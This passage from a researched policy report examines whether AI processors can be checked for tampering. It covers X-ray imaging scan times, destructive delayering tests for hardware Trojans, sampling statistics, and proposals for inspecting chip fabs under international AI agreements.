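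Tilting the chip also makes the image less certain. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used 2,000 scans of a 16 nm chip and still found some details ambiguous, especially the depth of features in the layers. The beam never crosses the chip at certain angles, so some information is missing however long the scan lasts.

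In 2024 the team reached a resolution of 4 nm, then a world record, on a commercial chip made with a 7 nm process. They had found that the X-ray beam wobbled slightly during each exposure and blurred the patterns. They replaced each long exposure with many short ones, used software to work out where the beam had been in each, and combined the exposures that matched. The images were sharp enough to show transistors as well as wires.

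For this record, the team went back to cutting out a sample, which was less than 5 µm wide. *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (Physics Today, 2024) reports that data collection took 40 hours. The equipment recorded about 14,000 points a second, each roughly 4 nm across, so it covered about 130 cubic micrometers in that time. A grain of table salt has several hundred thousand times that volume. The article also says that an upgrade of the Swiss Light Source, due for completion in 2025, could in theory reduce the 40 hours to one.

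### How long a whole AI chip would take

A large AI processor die is about 800 square millimeters. The table assumes that one instrument runs continuously and that scanning time grows in proportion to area. It leaves out the memory stacks beside the die.

| Scan | Resolution | Area scanned | Time taken | Estimated time for 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, overview | 500 nm | 0.3 mm square | 30 hours | 30 years |
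| 2019, close-up | 19 nm | Circle 40 µm wide | 60 hours | 4,400 years |
| 2024 | 4 nm | Circle 5 µm wide | 40 hours | 186,000 years |
| 2024, with the upgraded source | 4 nm | Circle 5 µm wide | 1 hour (in theory) | 4,600 years |

These are rough estimates, and a team scanning a whole chip would surely find ways to save time. Levi and Aeppli expected brighter sources and better X-ray optics to eventually increase the flux, the number of X-rays reaching the chip, by a factor of 10,000. If scanning sped up by the same factor, a whole die would take about five months at 19 nm and 19 years at 4 nm. They also predicted that scanning one square centimeter at 250 nm would take less than 30 hours. At that speed, a large AI die would take up to 10 days, but the image would be too coarse to show its finest wires.

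Even at 10 days per chip, scanning is far too slow for checking every chip. One instrument would take almost 12,000 years to scan the 434,000 good dies from the fab run in the earlier counting example.

Levi and Aeppli's 2022 prediction that improvements should make it possible within a few years to map entire chips in hours now looks too optimistic. Their equipment could hold an area of up to 1.2 by 1.2 cm, less than a fifth of a large AI die, and they considered scanning even that area at the highest resolution impractical. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), which Levi and Aeppli co-authored, acknowledges that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. The team plans to speed them up by taking advantage of chips' flat, regular layers, which should reduce the number of measurements needed.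 *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, March 2026) still found that non-destructive imaging either requires a synchrotron or has limited resolution.

### Can any non-destructive method image a leading-edge chip?

Non-destructive imaging probably has enough resolution for leading-edge chips, although some discussions of chip verification in 2025 claimed that no non-destructive method can image one. The 2024 scan showed the transistors of a 7 nm chip. Chips at 3 nm and 2 nm are newer, but the distances between their wires are much larger than their node names suggest, so a resolution of 4 nm should be enough to show most of their wiring too.

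The claim currently holds for whole chips. Nobody appears to have scanned an entire AI processor at the resolution of its smallest features, and judging by published scanning speeds, doing so would probably take too long to be useful.

"Non-destructive" also needs qualification. The 2017 and 2024 scans left the imaged structures intact, but the researchers had first cut them out of the chip. In 2019 the team kept the chip in one piece, but HEXUS, a technology news site, reported that it had to be polished to a thickness of 20 µm. An AI processor is unlikely to work after someone has removed it from its package and ground away most of its silicon. Long exposure to X-rays can also damage a chip, which is one reason Aidukas and colleagues want to reduce the dose.

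An inspector could more realistically scan only the part of a chip that matters most. Suppose a license-checking circuit occupies a square 0.1 mm on each side. A scan at 19 nm would take about 20 days at the 2019 speed, and a scan at 4 nm might take three weeks with the upgraded source. Scanning this circuit on a few chips from each production run would make it much harder to weaken the circuit undetected. But the inspector would learn nothing about the rest of the die, where another change might let the chip bypass the check.

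Even a perfect scan of the wiring might also miss some changes. Dorschel and colleagues note that changes to the manufacturing process can alter how a circuit behaves without leaving an obvious trace in an image. An electrical or power test might reveal such a change if the test program happened to use the affected circuit. For now, inspectors can see all the wiring of an advanced chip only by destroying it as they examine each layer with an electron microscope.

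## Taking sample chips apart, and what a sample proves

A laboratory can inspect a chip by stripping off one thin layer at a time (delayering), photographing each newly exposed surface, and comparing the photographs with the approved layout. This inspection gives more direct evidence of integrity than factory records or power measurements because the inspector sees the circuits themselves. But it destroys the chip, so the inspector can examine only a sample and has to draw conclusions from it about the chips that stay in use.

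### How a laboratory takes a chip apart

Laboratories start by removing the package, usually with acid that dissolves the plastic. According to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, laboratories often then cut straight through one chip, destroying it, to see the thickness and material of every layer. On the next chip, they remove the layers one at a time, using chemicals, fine abrasives, or a beam of ions that knocks atoms off the surface.

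The surface has to stay flat as the laboratory removes layers. A large AI processor is almost 30 mm across, while its thinnest layers are only tens of nanometers thick. If one corner wears away a little faster than another, the photograph shows parts of two layers at once. If the laboratory goes too deep, it destroys circuits it hasn't photographed yet. Karadağ and colleagues say that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, partly because such mistakes are irreversible.

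A scanning electron microscope takes the photographs. It sweeps a narrow beam of electrons over the surface and measures the electrons that come back from each point, which reveals much finer detail than visible light can. Each image covers only a tiny part of the chip, so the microscope takes a grid of overlapping images. Software uses the overlaps to stitch them into one picture of the layer, then lines up the pictures of different layers.

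Other software identifies the transistors, the wires, and the vias, which are small vertical connections between layers. If the inspector has the layout file, the software can compare the images with it directly. Without the file, the laboratory has to reconstruct the netlist and figure out what the circuit does, which takes far more work.

The comparison is also easier because engineers build most of a digital chip's logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, such as combining two signals. The layout file gives the type and position of every cell, so software can cut out the picture of each cell and check whether it looks like others of the same type.

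### The 2023 test with 40 planted changes

The best public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 German-Belgian study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They examined four real chips, one each at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. They assumed that the layout file was trustworthy and that any tampering happened in the fab or in transit.

Thorben Moos had designed the chips as part of a PhD, so the researchers had both the chips and the original files. They couldn't add circuits to the finished chips, so Moos altered the layout files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Each chip then differed from its file, much as it would if the chip had been altered instead.

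Moos's side, the red team, planted ten differences at random positions on each chip. In four places the chip had a logic cell that was missing from the file, and in six it had a different type of cell from the one in the file. Across the four chips, there were 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells, or about one in 85,000. The blue team had to find them without knowing what or where they were.

The blue team worked from the back of each chip. It milled away most of the silicon, dissolved the rest with a chemical, and photographed the lowest layer, which contains the cells. The picture of the 65 nm chip was stitched together from 4,225 images. Stitching distorted the pictures slightly, so the team corrected them to line up with the layout. The software then searched for vias where the layout showed only blank filler, and compared each remaining cell with a reference picture of its type.

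| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells checked | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area checked | 2.1 mm² | 1.8 mm² | 1.1 mm² | 1.0 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

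The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell. It missed three replaced cells, all on the 28 nm chip. The software also raised 517 false alarms, and dust or debris affected 161 cells across the four chips. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck can hide a whole row of cells.

For chips of this size, false alarms are a minor problem. On the 28 nm chip, the software flagged 367 cells, seven of which had really been changed, and a person could look at all of them in a day or so. But at the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms.

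This is good evidence that the method works on small, older chips, because the blue team did not know the answers and the researchers published their images, design data and software. It is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because the red team placed its changes at random, while an attacker would choose changes that were hard to see. The researchers photographed only the layer with the cells, so the test provides little evidence about changes to the wiring above. The 28 nm chip had only six replaced cells, and finding three of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

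The work took 146 hours of microscope time for about six square millimeters of chip. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told COMPAMED, a trade fair for medical technology suppliers, that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars. He thought the procedure was so complex and expensive that it was worthwhile only when somebody already had a concrete suspicion. He suggested that a design company could hire a specialized laboratory and give it the finished chips and the necessary parts of the layout. The company could probably keep some of its design secret, since the comparison relies mainly on the type and position of each cell.

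Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the published images in March 2026 with a different comparison method. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where bright flaws in the images interfered with the comparison. Dorschel and colleagues therefore suggest using the two methods together. They ran the analysis on a laptop and estimated two to four hours of manual review per chip. The original test results were already public, so this was not a second blind test.

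The reanalysis also found that some cells with different functions looked alike in the images, so sharper imaging alone may not be enough to tell them apart. Designers can avoid this problem by leaving such cells out. When Dorschel and colleagues did this for a small 28 nm processor, its area, speed and power use each changed by less than 0.05%. Buyers of security-critical chips therefore have little reason not to request it, but they have to do so before the design is finished, so it can't help with existing chips.

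### Chips at the nodes used for AI

Academic research on taking chips apart has not kept up with manufacturing. Karadağ and colleagues found that most papers studied nodes from 180 nm to 28 nm. Chipmakers introduced the 28 nm node around 2010, and the leading AI processors now use 5/4 nm and 3 nm processes. Only four papers covered chips at 22 nm or below, where the transistors have raised fins, and none covered the latest transistor design, gate-all-around, which reached production around 2022. The researchers conclude that nobody can properly verify chips at current nodes.

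That conclusion is probably a little too strong. Another 39 papers did not disclose which nodes they studied. In practice, these techniques are used mostly in national security and supply-chain work, where laboratories have good reasons to keep their best results secret. But a secret capability has limited use for assurance between rivals, because the inspecting party would have to reveal it to convince anyone else of a finding.

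The most advanced public demonstration of delayering a whole chip appears to be at the 10 nm node. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes work by the equipment maker Varioscale and the military contractor L3Harris. They ground the silicon on the back of the chip down to less than 5 micrometers thick and removed the rest with a gas. They then stripped the wiring layers with a beam of argon ions. Water vapor on the surface made different materials wear away at similar speeds, and ultraviolet light from the atoms showed which material the beam had reached.

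The resulting images showed individual wires and vias in the first few layers. Some areas wore away more slowly than others, which left material from the layer above. Uneven brightness along the wires also made them hard to trace with conventional software, although early attempts with AI looked more promising. The work shows that a laboratory can expose the circuits of a 10 nm chip, but it wasn't a search for tampering, so it provides no detection rate.

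Reading the images accurately is a separate problem. *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) adapted an image-recognition model from Meta to trace the wires of 14 chips, with features down to 20 nm. The team counted only mistakes that would change the circuit, such as a broken wire or a false connection. After training on seven of the chips, the model had an error rate of 0.72% on new images of those chips and 5.53% on the other seven. The best earlier method that the team could reproduce had error rates of 4.44% and 22.25%. When trained on all 14 chips, the adapted model had an error rate of 0.62%.

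This is a big improvement, but if software misread 0.62% of a chip's billion wires, someone would have to explain about six million discrepancies. A laboratory with the layout file could reduce that number by taking a second, sharper image wherever the first one disagreed with the file. It would have to do this before stripping the layer.

Better software needs more training images. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) notes that delayering and imaging even one chip takes so much time and money that any single organization struggles to collect enough data. It examines federated learning, in which several organizations train one model together without sharing their images. That would suit this field, since Gehrmann and colleagues could not publish their images for legal reasons.

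The time required depends heavily on the microscope. At the speed of the 2023 test on the 28 nm chip, photographing one layer of an 800 mm² AI processor would take about 3.4 years. *EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) set a goal of scanning a 4 by 4 mm chip at 22 nm in less than a day. The plan was to scan the whole area coarsely and then take sharp images only of the parts that mattered. At that rate, the AI processor would take up to 50 days.

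Microscopes with many beams are much faster. One that recorded a billion pixels a second, at 5 nm per pixel, would photograph a layer of the AI processor in about nine hours, and 20 layers in just over a week. At one byte per pixel, the images would fill about 640 terabytes. Gehrmann and colleagues report that hundreds of gigabytes is typical today, and that preparation and imaging take weeks to months before analysis starts. With a fast enough microscope, most of the effort for an AI processor would probably go into delayering and analysis.

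### How many chips an inspector must destroy

Suppose a batch contains N chips, K of them altered, and the inspector takes apart n chips chosen at random. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Of those samples, C(N−K, n) contain no altered chip. If the examination never misses an alteration, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

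1 − C(N−K, n) / C(N, n)

If two of ten chips are altered and an inspector samples three, 56 of the 120 possible samples contain only good chips. The inspector therefore has a 53% chance of finding an altered chip.

The table shows how many chips an inspector would have to destroy from a batch of one million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

| Altered chips in the batch | Chips to destroy |
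|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | About 300 |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 100 | About 29,500 |
| 10 | About 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

Sampling is an efficient way to detect widespread tampering, but it is likely to miss a handful of altered chips. If ten chips in a batch of a million are altered, a sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including any of them. If only one is altered, the inspector has to destroy almost the whole batch to be confident of finding it.

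For large batches, an inspector can estimate the required sample size by dividing three by the share of altered chips. If 1% are altered, the sample is 3 / 0.01 = 300 chips, whether the batch contains a million chips or a hundred million. Small batches need a separate calculation because the sample is a large share of the batch. With ten altered chips in an order of 1,000, the inspector would have to destroy 258, more than a quarter of the order. This is a drawback for military buyers, whose orders are often this small.

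By the same shortcut, an inspector who takes apart 300 random chips from a million and finds no alterations has good evidence that fewer than 1% are altered. But almost 10,000 could still be altered. Becker told COMPAMED that checking a few random chips from a batch could rule out a Trojan with high probability. This is correct if the Trojan is in most of the batch. Checking five chips would have a 97% chance of revealing a change present in half the batch, but only a 5% chance if 1% were altered.

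Whether 1% is good enough depends on what the altered chips could do. One might be enough to leak secrets from a military network, but evading a limit on AI training would take thousands. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year, out of a possible 2.5 billion. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting it.

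Even the larger figure is only about 0.02% of the assumed stock, so losing the chips would be tolerable. The laboratory work is the harder part. At one chip per laboratory per week, even 58,000 chips would occupy more than 1,100 laboratories for a year. Checking a single production run is more realistic. For a run of a million AI processors with 10,000 altered, imaging the 300 samples at a week per chip would take one microscope about six years, or six microscopes about a year.

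Quick tests can further reduce the number of chips an inspector has to take apart. In the earlier power-screening example, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate flagged about 1,000 good chips and nine of the ten altered ones in a shipment of 100,000. To have a 95% chance of finding an altered chip, an inspector would have to take apart about 25,900 chips chosen from the whole shipment, but only about 285 chosen from the flagged ones. The example assumes that the test works this well on AI processors, which nobody has shown.

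### When the examination can miss a change

The figures so far assume that the laboratory recognizes every altered chip it takes apart. If it recognizes one with probability q, the chance of finding at least one becomes roughly:

1 − (1 − q × n/N)^K

Suppose q, the chance that the inspector recognizes an altered chip when examining it, is 50%. If 1% of a million chips are altered, the inspector now has to destroy about 600 chips instead of 300 to have 95% confidence of finding at least one altered chip. If ten chips are altered, the sample doubles from 259,000 to about 518,000. If only one is altered, 95% confidence is impossible, because even destroying the entire batch gives only a 50% chance of recognizing the altered chip.

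The same calculation applies to arms control. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, studied how inspectors could look for nuclear weapons hidden among 7,852 Starlink satellites. Inspecting a random tenth of them would give a 37% chance of catching a country that had hidden five warheads. That is close to what the formula gives if each inspection detects a warhead 90% of the time. Perfect instruments would raise the chance only to 41%, so sample size matters more here than inspection quality. A 37% risk of exposure might still deter a country with a lot to lose.

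The formula assumes that each examination is an independent chance to recognize the change, which is often untrue for chips. The assumption is reasonable if the laboratory misses changes because of dust, since the dust will probably land somewhere else on the next chip. But if the change itself is hard to see in the images, the laboratory would miss it on every chip, and 300 clean results would provide little more evidence than one. An inspector who suspects this should add a different kind of examination instead of examining more chips.

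To estimate q, somebody has to test the laboratory on chips with known changes. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a discussion of hardware Trojans at the Crypto Academic Workshop, suggests mixing a few deliberately altered chips into the sample and revealing which they were after the laboratory has reported. This would also expose a laboratory that hadn't done the work. But the manufacturer would have to make the altered chips, which could create new opportunities for tampering. The workshop also did not settle what should happen if the laboratory missed an altered chip.

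Altering the layout file, as Moos did, avoids having to make altered chips. The inspecting party could give the laboratory several versions of the file, some with planted differences, and see whether it found them. The laboratory would have to receive the files from someone it couldn't collude with.

### A change to a mask and a change to a few wafers

A change to a mask appears on every chip printed from it, so K equals N if the fab used the altered mask for the whole run. Taking apart one chip is then enough if the laboratory recognizes the change. A laboratory with an independent 50% chance of recognizing it on each chip would need to take apart five chips for a 97% chance of finding it. Destructive inspection works best in this case, which matters because altering a mask is the most obvious way for a dishonest foundry to tamper with a very large number of chips.

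However, a fab may use several copies of the same mask, make the same product at two sites, or replace a worn or damaged mask in the middle of a run. The inspector therefore needs chips made with each set of masks and from the whole production period, because early samples can't be used to check masks introduced later.

Someone could also alter only part of a run, for example by processing a few wafers differently. Suppose each wafer yields about 43 good AI dies, as in the earlier counting example. A run of a million good dies would take about 23,000 wafers, or about 920 lots of 25. If one lot is altered, about 1,100 chips are affected, and the inspector would have to destroy about 2,800 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of finding one. If only one wafer is altered, the inspector would have to destroy about 67,000.

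The inspector can do better by spreading the sample evenly. Taking one die from each lot, about 920 in total, would guarantee that the sample includes a die from the altered lot. If only a single wafer were altered, the inspector would need one die from every wafer, or about 23,000. This works only if the whole lot or wafer is altered and the inspector knows which lot or wafer each die came from. If the manufacturer's records are the only evidence of that, the manufacturer could substitute dies from a clean wafer.

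Taking the dies before the wafers leave the fab would solve part of this problem. It would also let the inspector take apart rejects and leave the good dies for sale, because a die that fails its electrical tests usually has the same printed pattern as its working neighbors. With a yield of 70%, each wafer in the example has about 19 rejects. The manufacturer would lose almost nothing, although the laboratory would have just as much work. Dies taken this early would not show whether chips were swapped during packaging and delivery, so the inspector would also need a smaller sample of finished chips.

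Someone who wants to harm one customer could swap in a few altered chips after production. A sample from the whole run would almost certainly miss them. The customer has to sample its own deliveries, and even then it will probably not find the altered chips without destroying a large share of the order.

### Why the inspecting party has to choose

All these calculations assume that every chip is equally likely to be sampled. If the manufacturer picks the chips, it can pick good ones, and then even a very large sample proves nothing about the rest. The same is true if the manufacturer can predict which chips an inspector will pick. For example, if the inspector always takes the first lot of the month, the manufacturer can leave that lot alone and tamper with others.

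The inspecting party therefore has to draw the sample after production, once the manufacturer has committed to a complete list of the chips, so that the fab can't adjust its wafers to suit the result. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* proposes this order, with the list on a public blockchain and a source of random numbers that anyone can check. It also suggests letting whistleblowers nominate particular chips if they put down a deposit. A tip from someone inside the fab could be more useful than thousands of random samples when only a few chips are altered.

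Two sides that distrust each other can produce a random number together. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of it, so that neither can change its number later. They then reveal both numbers and add them, and the total determines which chips to take. As long as one side chose its number at random, the other can't control the total. Refusing to reveal a number must count as a failed inspection, because otherwise the side that reveals second could back out if it disliked the result.

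The workshop notes also warn against relying on a buyer's own sample. A data center that wants to assure its customers could collude with the manufacturer, so the customers need someone independent to choose and examine the chips. The chips must stay under seal or in sight of both sides until they reach the laboratory, or the manufacturer could swap them.

Even a properly drawn sample represents only the chips on the list it was drawn from. If the fab left 10,000 altered chips off that list, no sample could include them, so the inspecting party has to check the chip count first.

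If a laboratory reports that a chip was altered, the manufacturer could accuse it of making a mistake or inventing the evidence, because the analysis destroyed the chip. One option in the workshop notes is to stop halfway and keep the rest of the chip as proof, but a half-destroyed chip can no longer use its secret key to show which chip it was. Another is to do the analysis in public, as some places do with vote recounts.

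A dispute over a change in a mask is fairly easy to settle. Any other chip printed from that mask should show the same change, so the manufacturer can choose a second laboratory to repeat the test on one of them. If the change affected a single wafer, the inspector should keep a few of its other dies under seal for the same purpose. If it affected only one chip, the images and the custody record are the only evidence left.

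## Inspecting chip factories under an international agreement

A government that suspects a rival state of tampering cannot sue the manufacturer or find another supplier, as a buyer who disputes a laboratory's finding can. The two governments would therefore have to agree in advance what inspectors may see, count and take away. No treaty gives inspectors this kind of access to chip fabs. Researchers have proposed such inspections, mostly as part of agreements to limit dangerous AI development, and several of the proposals treat the host state as the party most likely to cheat.

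### What inspectors would do

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements on AI. Seven include a registry of chips and their locations, six include tracking of chip production, and only three include inspections of chip factories. Most of the proposals focus on what happens in data centers, so factory inspection is one of the less developed ideas.

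The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI, has published one of the most detailed draft agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would set up an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a technical body with a division for chip tracking and manufacturing safeguards. The council would approve challenge inspections, in which one side asks to inspect a particular site. But it would act only by consensus, so either country could block a challenge inspection of its own fabs unless the final text made an exception. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

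Most leading-edge fabs are in Taiwan, which could not easily sign such a treaty because many governments do not recognize it as a state. The drafters cite Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

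Inspections would start from each state's declaration of its fabs and related plants. The notes to a draft treaty published on If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, suggest monitoring the makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fabs that make processor dies, and every later step up to server assembly. They also cover extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. The notes recommend stricter limits on selling manufacturing equipment than on selling chips. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a country that bought the equipment could build up its own chip industry and then leave the treaty.

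*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), describes how inspectors would monitor a declared fab. They would install cameras, interview employees and audit the inventory to check that the fab has the capacity it declared, builds the agreed security features into its chips, and makes and ships nothing without authorization. Interviews are a weak check if the host state can punish employees for honest answers. But a false story is harder to keep consistent if inspectors question people separately about the same shift.

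*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes safeguards for manufacturing a small security chip that would sit beside an AI processor and prove, or enforce, compliance with agreed rules. One representative of each major bloc would be on site at all times. Each manufacturing machine might be locked to the approved design until an international representative authorized a different one. Finished chips would go to randomly chosen test sites, and customers would receive a random mix, so nobody could arrange to buy a tampered batch. Intelligence agencies and other groups would be invited to attack the production process and rewarded if they succeeded.

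Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time staff, because a week has 168 hours and a normal working week about 40. Each side would therefore need at least 21 people to keep someone at the mask shop, the mask store, the wafer line, the test floor and the packaging plant. That is affordable, but five people on duty can't watch hundreds of machines, so they would depend heavily on cameras and automatic logs.

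Aarne and Petrie also propose registering fabs, manufacturing equipment, data centers and AI chips, and checking the entries through random visits. At a fab, inspectors would look for production lines making unregistered AI chips. They would also confirm that each machine was still on the production line where its owner had registered it, since a missing machine may have been moved to a secret fab.

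### Secret fabs and small diversions

Inspectors can check what a state declares much more easily than they can show that it has declared everything. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a covert fab for leading AI chips today, because such a fab is too large and complex. Scher and Thiergart also think a secret chip supply chain would be very difficult to build. They suggest watching for one with satellites, informants and whistleblower programs, and tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts whose skills it would need.

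If states could not track a fab's output, they could halt its production. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown from satellite images and electricity use, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Confirming that a fab is idle is easier than confirming that a working fab is reporting its output accurately. But a shutdown would also stop production of chips that the treaty allows, and it would not affect chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

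How accurate the count has to be depends on what the treaty bans. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 processors. In the earlier counting example, one wafer yielded about 43 good dies, so a single missing wafer could supply a cluster well above that threshold. The draft would also ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. In the same example, a fab that misstated its yield by half a percentage point could hide 3,100 H100-class dies. If someone managed to package and install them, they could together perform about 3 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the limit in about four days at full speed, though in practice it might take two or three times as long. A treaty this strict would therefore need a much more accurate count than an export quota would.

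### Two judgments about feasibility

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as "High", meaning that they know of no major technological obstacle, and estimate that it would take less than a year to design and implement. The rating does not cover whether governments are likely to agree, since all of their estimates assume political will similar to that in the United States after the September 11 attacks.

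The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that advanced chips are difficult to verify unless the states involved build them cooperatively. One reason is that foundries such as TSMC and designers such as NVIDIA keep their lead partly through trade secrets that inspections of production could reveal. Their home governments would see this as an economic and perhaps a military risk. Harack and colleagues expect "intense pushback" unless somebody develops a way to verify production without revealing the secrets.

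Their other reason is that inspectors can't make up for poor access to the fab by examining the chips afterwards. They know of no non-destructive way to image a leading-edge chip's tens of billions of transistors, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. They say destructive sampling may be enough if a cheat would have to alter many chips, but not if one altered chip could give an outsider access to the data on a whole cluster.

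The two reports disagree less than these conclusions suggest. Aaron Scher is an author of both, although the Oxford Martin report says that its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it. Scher and Thiergart mostly ask whether inspectors could confirm how much a fab makes and where the chips go, while Harack and colleagues ask whether a state could trust what is inside a chip. Harack and colleagues don't claim that chips are hard to count, and they treat supply chain monitoring as important for many agreements.

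However, the questions overlap, because Scher and Thiergart's inspectors would also check that the fab was adding the agreed security features. Watching a production line can't show that such a feature works as designed. They seem to recognize this, since they list evaluating chip designs and testing randomly selected chips as a separate task. Their one-year estimate for fab inspections should therefore not be read as an estimate for verifying integrity.

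A year looks optimistic even for checking quantity. The managers of the Pentagon's GPS program needed more than two years just to get access to the technology they wanted, even from friendly companies. A government with emergency powers could move faster, and a few inspectors could probably start counting wafers at the main fabs within a year if the host states cooperated. Reaching the accuracy MIRI's draft would need could take considerably longer.

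### An illustrative cooperative run

As a hypothetical example of building a chip cooperatively, suppose that state A has a fab that will make 10,000 wafers of an AI processor, and that A and its rival, state B, both want to know that the chips match a design they have approved.

Engineers from both sides start by reviewing the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest having designers justify each choice in detail, because a choice that seems worse than the alternatives may have a hidden purpose. They mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that a dishonest designer could overstate or understate a chip's performance, or misuse the authority to sign software updates after delivery, so the reviewers need to agree on who can approve updates and how to cancel a signing key. They could not examine every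 part of a design with tens of billions of transistors, so they would probably focus on the security circuits and whatever could bypass them.

Each side then computes a hash of the approved layout file, and both sign it. At the mask shop, inspectors from both sides check the hash when staff load the file. The foundry then makes its usual adjustments, which change the file and its hash. To confirm that the adjustments are legitimate, the inspectors have to repeat them on a computer that both sides trust, or compare the results with the approved layout. They record the hash of the adjusted file, and a machine checks each finished mask against that file.

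Both sides seal the containers that hold the masks. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter and photographs as a cheap way to identify registered chips, and this could work for containers too, because the glitter dries in a random pattern that is very hard to copy. The fab has to open a container each time it takes the mask out to print with it, clean it or repair it, so someone must witness or film each opening.

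During production, the fab logs every wafer's movements and immediately sends both sides a hash of each entry. The inspectors count wafers in and out, including scrap. When the run is finished and the fab has committed to a full list of dies, the two sides jointly generate a random number to choose the samples. Each side takes some of the samples to its own laboratory, and they keep spares under both sides' seals in case the laboratories disagree.

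The table shows what each step would leave unproved and which secrets it would expose to the other side.

| Step | Left unproved | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the design | That the reviewers found every hidden weakness | The chip's full design |
| Recording the hash | That the fab uses this file | Almost none |
| Witnessing mask making | That no second set of masks exists | How the foundry adjusts layouts for its process |
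| Sealing the masks | That the fab used only these masks, with the agreed process settings | How often the fab uses each mask |
| Logging the wafers | That the entries are true, and that nobody swapped wafers between checks | Yield, production speed and perhaps the order of steps |
| Taking random samples | That no unsampled chip was altered, and that the microscopes can show every kind of change | Some of the chip's structure |

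An altered mask would be difficult to hide in this run because the cheater would have to deceive the witnesses in the mask shop and then two laboratories, one of them in the rival state. Changing the process settings on a few wafers is a more serious problem because it would leave the masks untouched, and both the random sample and the microscopes might miss it.

The steps also differ in how much of the manufacturer's confidential information they would expose. Anyone who buys a finished chip can take it apart, as TechInsights does, so destructive sampling reveals relatively little that a competitor could not already learn. The layout adjustments and process settings are much more sensitive because a buyer can't read them directly off the chip. Negotiators would therefore find it easier to agree on counting and sampling than on access to the mask shop. Counting and sampling would still provide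 good evidence about widespread tampering, provided the designer shared enough of the layout for the laboratories to compare it with the sampled chips.

The losses would also be unequal. The United States and its partners have most of the leading-edge fabs, so Chinese inspectors would have more to learn from visits than American inspectors. US export controls are meant to keep much of this knowledge from China, and they generally treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. The US government would have to make an exception to these rules before inspections could begin.

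The two sides could reduce the problem by using an older process, where the secrets are less valuable and laboratories can image the circuits more reliably. But Harack and colleagues warn that chips simple enough to check directly would probably perform worse, and the loss would be greatest for AI processors. An older process would better suit a small security chip like the one Aarne and Petrie propose. A fab could dedicate a line to such a chip and lock the machines to one design, which a commercial fab with many customers could not do without turning away work.

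Aarne and Petrie believe that even an imperfect version of their measures would probably make production harder to attack than the finished devices. This is reasonable for a security chip that both sides design together and make on a dedicated line. An ordinary AI processor made in a busy commercial fab would be open to more kinds of tampering, and the fab would have more secrets to protect, which would make inspection harder.

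### Layers, tiers and neutral verifiers

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an April 2026 paper by Ilhan and colleagues, attempts to design assurance for this kind of production. Its threat model covers the whole path from design through manufacturing and highlights the attacks that would do the most damage. The paper proposes countering them with defense in depth, the layered checking mentioned earlier.

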